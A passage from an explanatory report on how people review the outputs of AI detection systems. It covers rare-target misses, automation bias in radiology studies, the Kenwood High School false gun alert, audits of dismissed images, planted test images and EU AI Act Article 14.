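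The effect doesn't appear in every experiment. Caruso and colleagues describe the results of early studies of radiologists as mixed. They cite two more recent experiments, one on road hazards and one on cancerous blood cells, in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only if they received feedback on their answers. Across the analysis, the effect was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there. Reviewers seldom get such feedback at work, so laboratory results may overstate how often they miss targets.

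Published estimates of how much more often people miss rare targets may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. However, the effect grew as targets became rarer, and few of the experiments used targets as rare as a dog on a railway track. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices, so expertise probably isn't enough to prevent these misses.

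*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compares two readings of 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme. Half the mammograms came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the original radiologists found 61% of these cancers and called back 2% of the healthy women. Three radiologists who later read the same mammograms as one set found 81% and called back 33%. The researchers hadn't told these three how common cancer was in the set, but think they gradually noticed. The three also worked without earlier images or patient histories, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

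Referral could make reviewers more alert by increasing the share of frames they see that contain the target. If 20 of 10,000 railway frames show a small dog, a person who views every frame sees a dog in 0.2% of them. If the system refers 100 frames, including five that show a dog, the reviewer sees a dog in 5% of them. But the reviewer can't catch the dogs in the other 15 frames, because the system didn't refer them.

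### Deference to the model's output

A reviewer who sees the model's answer may accept it even when the image contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table combines their results with the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023):

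| Experience | Radiologists | Graded correctly, right suggestion | Graded correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are not estimates of how often radiologists make mistakes using a real product. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI system was simulated. The researchers also chose its error rate, and the right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, which may not have been equally difficult.

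Later studies also found deference, though often less of it:

- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI program's output. Correct output raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong output lowered it by 4.8. Among students, wrong output lowered it by 9.6 points.
- *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% without AI. The rate for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%.

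The aneurysm result concerns false alarms. For small targets, the greater danger is that a reviewer sees no mark on the image and stops looking. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study gives some evidence of this. Six weeks after the first session, the three radiologists read the same mammograms again, this time with scores and marks from a commercial AI program:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
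| All cancers found | 307 of 379 | 284 of 379 |
| Invasive cancers up to 15 mm found | 134 of 161 | 119 of 161 |
| Invasive cancers over 15 mm found | 134 of 170 | 128 of 170 |
| Healthy women called back | 33% | 14% |
| Average reading time | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found. Small cancers accounted for most of the net loss. The program's threshold was set for ordinary screening, which may have led the radiologists to read more as they would in a normal clinic. The session with AI always came second, so practice or a change in expectations could also have contributed. A hospital with too many callbacks might prefer the results with AI, as long as it knows that it will miss some small cancers it would otherwise have found.

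### Viewing time and displayed size

Extra time helps most when a reviewer would otherwise leave part of the image unexamined. In CAMELYON16, one pathologist with no time limit reached an AUC of 0.966, while eleven with limited time averaged 0.810. Differences in skill may explain part of that gap.

In simpler searches, forcing people to slow down has done little to help them find rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and two people searching together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven increased detection. That change, which added short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, also increased false alarms. Other researchers used eye tracking to show people which parts of a display they hadn't yet looked at, but this didn't make their searches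 more thorough.

A reviewer can also miss a small object when the image is shrunk to fit the screen. Suppose a control room displays 16 railway cameras in a four-by-four grid on a monitor 1,920 pixels wide. Each frame shrinks to a quarter of its width, and the dog shrinks from 60 pixels to 15, about its size in the classifier's input. The reviewer then has little more detail than the classifier that missed the dog.

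People also use different details at different sizes. In *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had seven people identify objects in 1,050 ImageNet pictures, each shown for a fifth of a second at one of three sizes. By adding noise that hid coarse or fine detail, they found that people relied on finer details of the object in larger pictures. The study doesn't report how accuracy changed with size, so it supports enlarging the image only indirectly.

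Large targets can go unnoticed too. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. Someone checking railway images for animals could similarly overlook a fallen branch, even on a large screen.

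### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Omnilert's software flagged the bag of Doritos in his hand as a possible gun, with a probability of 90% according to the students' lawsuit.

People reviewed the alert at two stages and reached opposite conclusions. Omnilert's monitoring team saw "what appeared to be a firearm", a company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner, and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the rest of the timeline:

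| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

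The district's reviewers had therefore corrected the error within two minutes. Police came because the principal had received the original alert but didn't know about the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner, citing the inspector general's findings, reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after speaking to the police, who had already cleared the grounds.

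Allen says officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him. The four students sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. The inspector general found no evidence that the software had singled out Allen because of his race, a finding his grandfather disputes.

The image was apparently ambiguous. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and movement of Allen's hand and the reflective object in it. Omnilert's spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the object still looked like a gun to most people, while Allen, who had seen the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips.

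Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people get alerts and have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. On the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, the students' lawyers recommend that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers.

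A district could also withhold each alert from principals until reviewers confirm it. That would probably have prevented the armed response at Kenwood, but it would delay a warning about a real gun. The shooting at Antioch High School lasted only seconds, so a two-minute review would have come too late. Making cancellations impossible to overlook avoids this delay.

### Full-size crops and independent first readings

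A review screen can show the whole frame beside an enlarged crop from the original camera image. The crop provides detail, and the frame shows where the object is. ImageNet's annotators needed both to identify some tiny objects.

Cropping works well for alarms from a detector, because the detector's box shows where to crop. When a classifier refers an image without a location, the software should let the reviewer look through the full-size frame in sections, because a crop chosen by the model could draw attention away from the target. Crops don't settle every case. Omnilert's notifications can include video and enlarged images, and the reviewers of the Kenwood alert still disagreed.

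A reviewer can limit automation bias by recording an answer before seeing the model's. This preserves a record of the reviewer's independent judgment, but the reviewer may still change a correct answer afterwards. In the X-ray study, participants first answered without AI, and wrong AI output still lowered their final accuracy.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents revised their readings of mammograms. When residents changed a grade, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had missed and that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

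For small targets, it is safer to act on a target reported at either stage. In the Swedish study, keeping every cancer found in either session would have caught 323 of 379, or 85% (307 found without AI plus 16 found only with it), compared with 81% without AI and 75% with it. It would also have caused more false alarms, with at least 33% of the healthy women called back.

Another option is to add a second independent reader, but evidence is mixed on whether this reduces the low-prevalence effect. Two people looking at the same shrunken image may also miss the same dog.

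### Auditing the images that the system dismisses

Reviewing alarms and referrals does not show how many targets are in the images the system classified as target-free with high confidence. An operator can estimate this number by having people check a random sample of those images at full resolution. The case for these audits rests mainly on sampling arithmetic rather than trials.

Small audits reveal little when targets are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 independent railway frames show a small dog. At the rates used above, the system misses about seven of them, which are among the roughly 9,900 frames it dismisses. An audit of 300 dismissed frames has an 81% chance of finding no dogs, even though the system misses more than a third of the frames that show one. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator needs to check about 4,200 dismissed frames, which takes nearly six hours at five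 seconds each. Estimating the miss rate with any precision would take many times more frames.

The operator can improve the odds by sampling suspicious frames more heavily, such as those with a slightly raised dog probability or movement far down the track. Each miss found then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If πᵢ is the chance that the audit included the frame with miss i, the estimated total number of misses is

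$$\hat{M} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

If reviewers audit 20% of the suspicious frames and 2% of the others, each missed dog they find counts as 5 misses in a suspicious frame and 50 in any other frame. The audit must include some frames that aren't suspicious, because the smallest dogs may have no effect on the model's output.

Records made outside the system can also reveal misses. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used later diagnoses in a regional cancer registry to count the cancers that radiologists had missed. A railway could compare its alerts with drivers' reports of animals on the line. Audits and records usually come too late to prevent harm from a particular miss, but they help the operator set a better threshold.

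### Planted test images

An operator can make targets less rare for reviewers by adding images with known targets. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Many countries require the system, mainly to train screeners and monitor each one's performance.

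In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes, and 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 test displays to 250 ordinary ones, with feedback only on the tests, made students more likely to find the T in the ordinary displays. False alarms remained below 2.2%.

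The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In a second experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every test display contained the same letter, detection of that letter improved, but detection of the other did not. In a third experiment, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, but eye tracking showed that people didn't inspect more items. They looked first at items resembling the letter that appeared most often in the tests, which may explain why the benefit was limited to that letter.

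Planting pictures of large, nearby dogs might therefore do little to help reviewers detect distant ones. A railway's test images should include small dogs, as well as people, deer and fallen branches, at the sizes and in the weather that reviewers will encounter. These experiments used letters and student volunteers, so the size of the benefit in a control room is uncertain.

Planted images also add work. To raise the share of images with a small dog from 0.2% to 10%, the operator would have to add about 1,090 planted images to every 10,000 real ones. Planted images shown directly to a reviewer measure only the reviewer's performance. To test the camera, classifier and reviewer together, the operator has to put a dummy dog on the track.

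### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
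- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Being able to override an output helps with a false alarm but not with a miss that nobody sees. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to view every image or audit dismissed ones, and it sets no minimum recall. It does require that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, which gives an operator grounds to ask a supplier for recall figures by target size.

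For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, the article generally also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects people from false matches but doesn't help find someone the system failed to match. Omnilert's software looks for objects and doesn't identify people, so this rule wouldn't cover it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. Most high-risk systems would have had to comply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the requirements (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote face recognition, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need independent safety checks under EU law, which include many medical devices.
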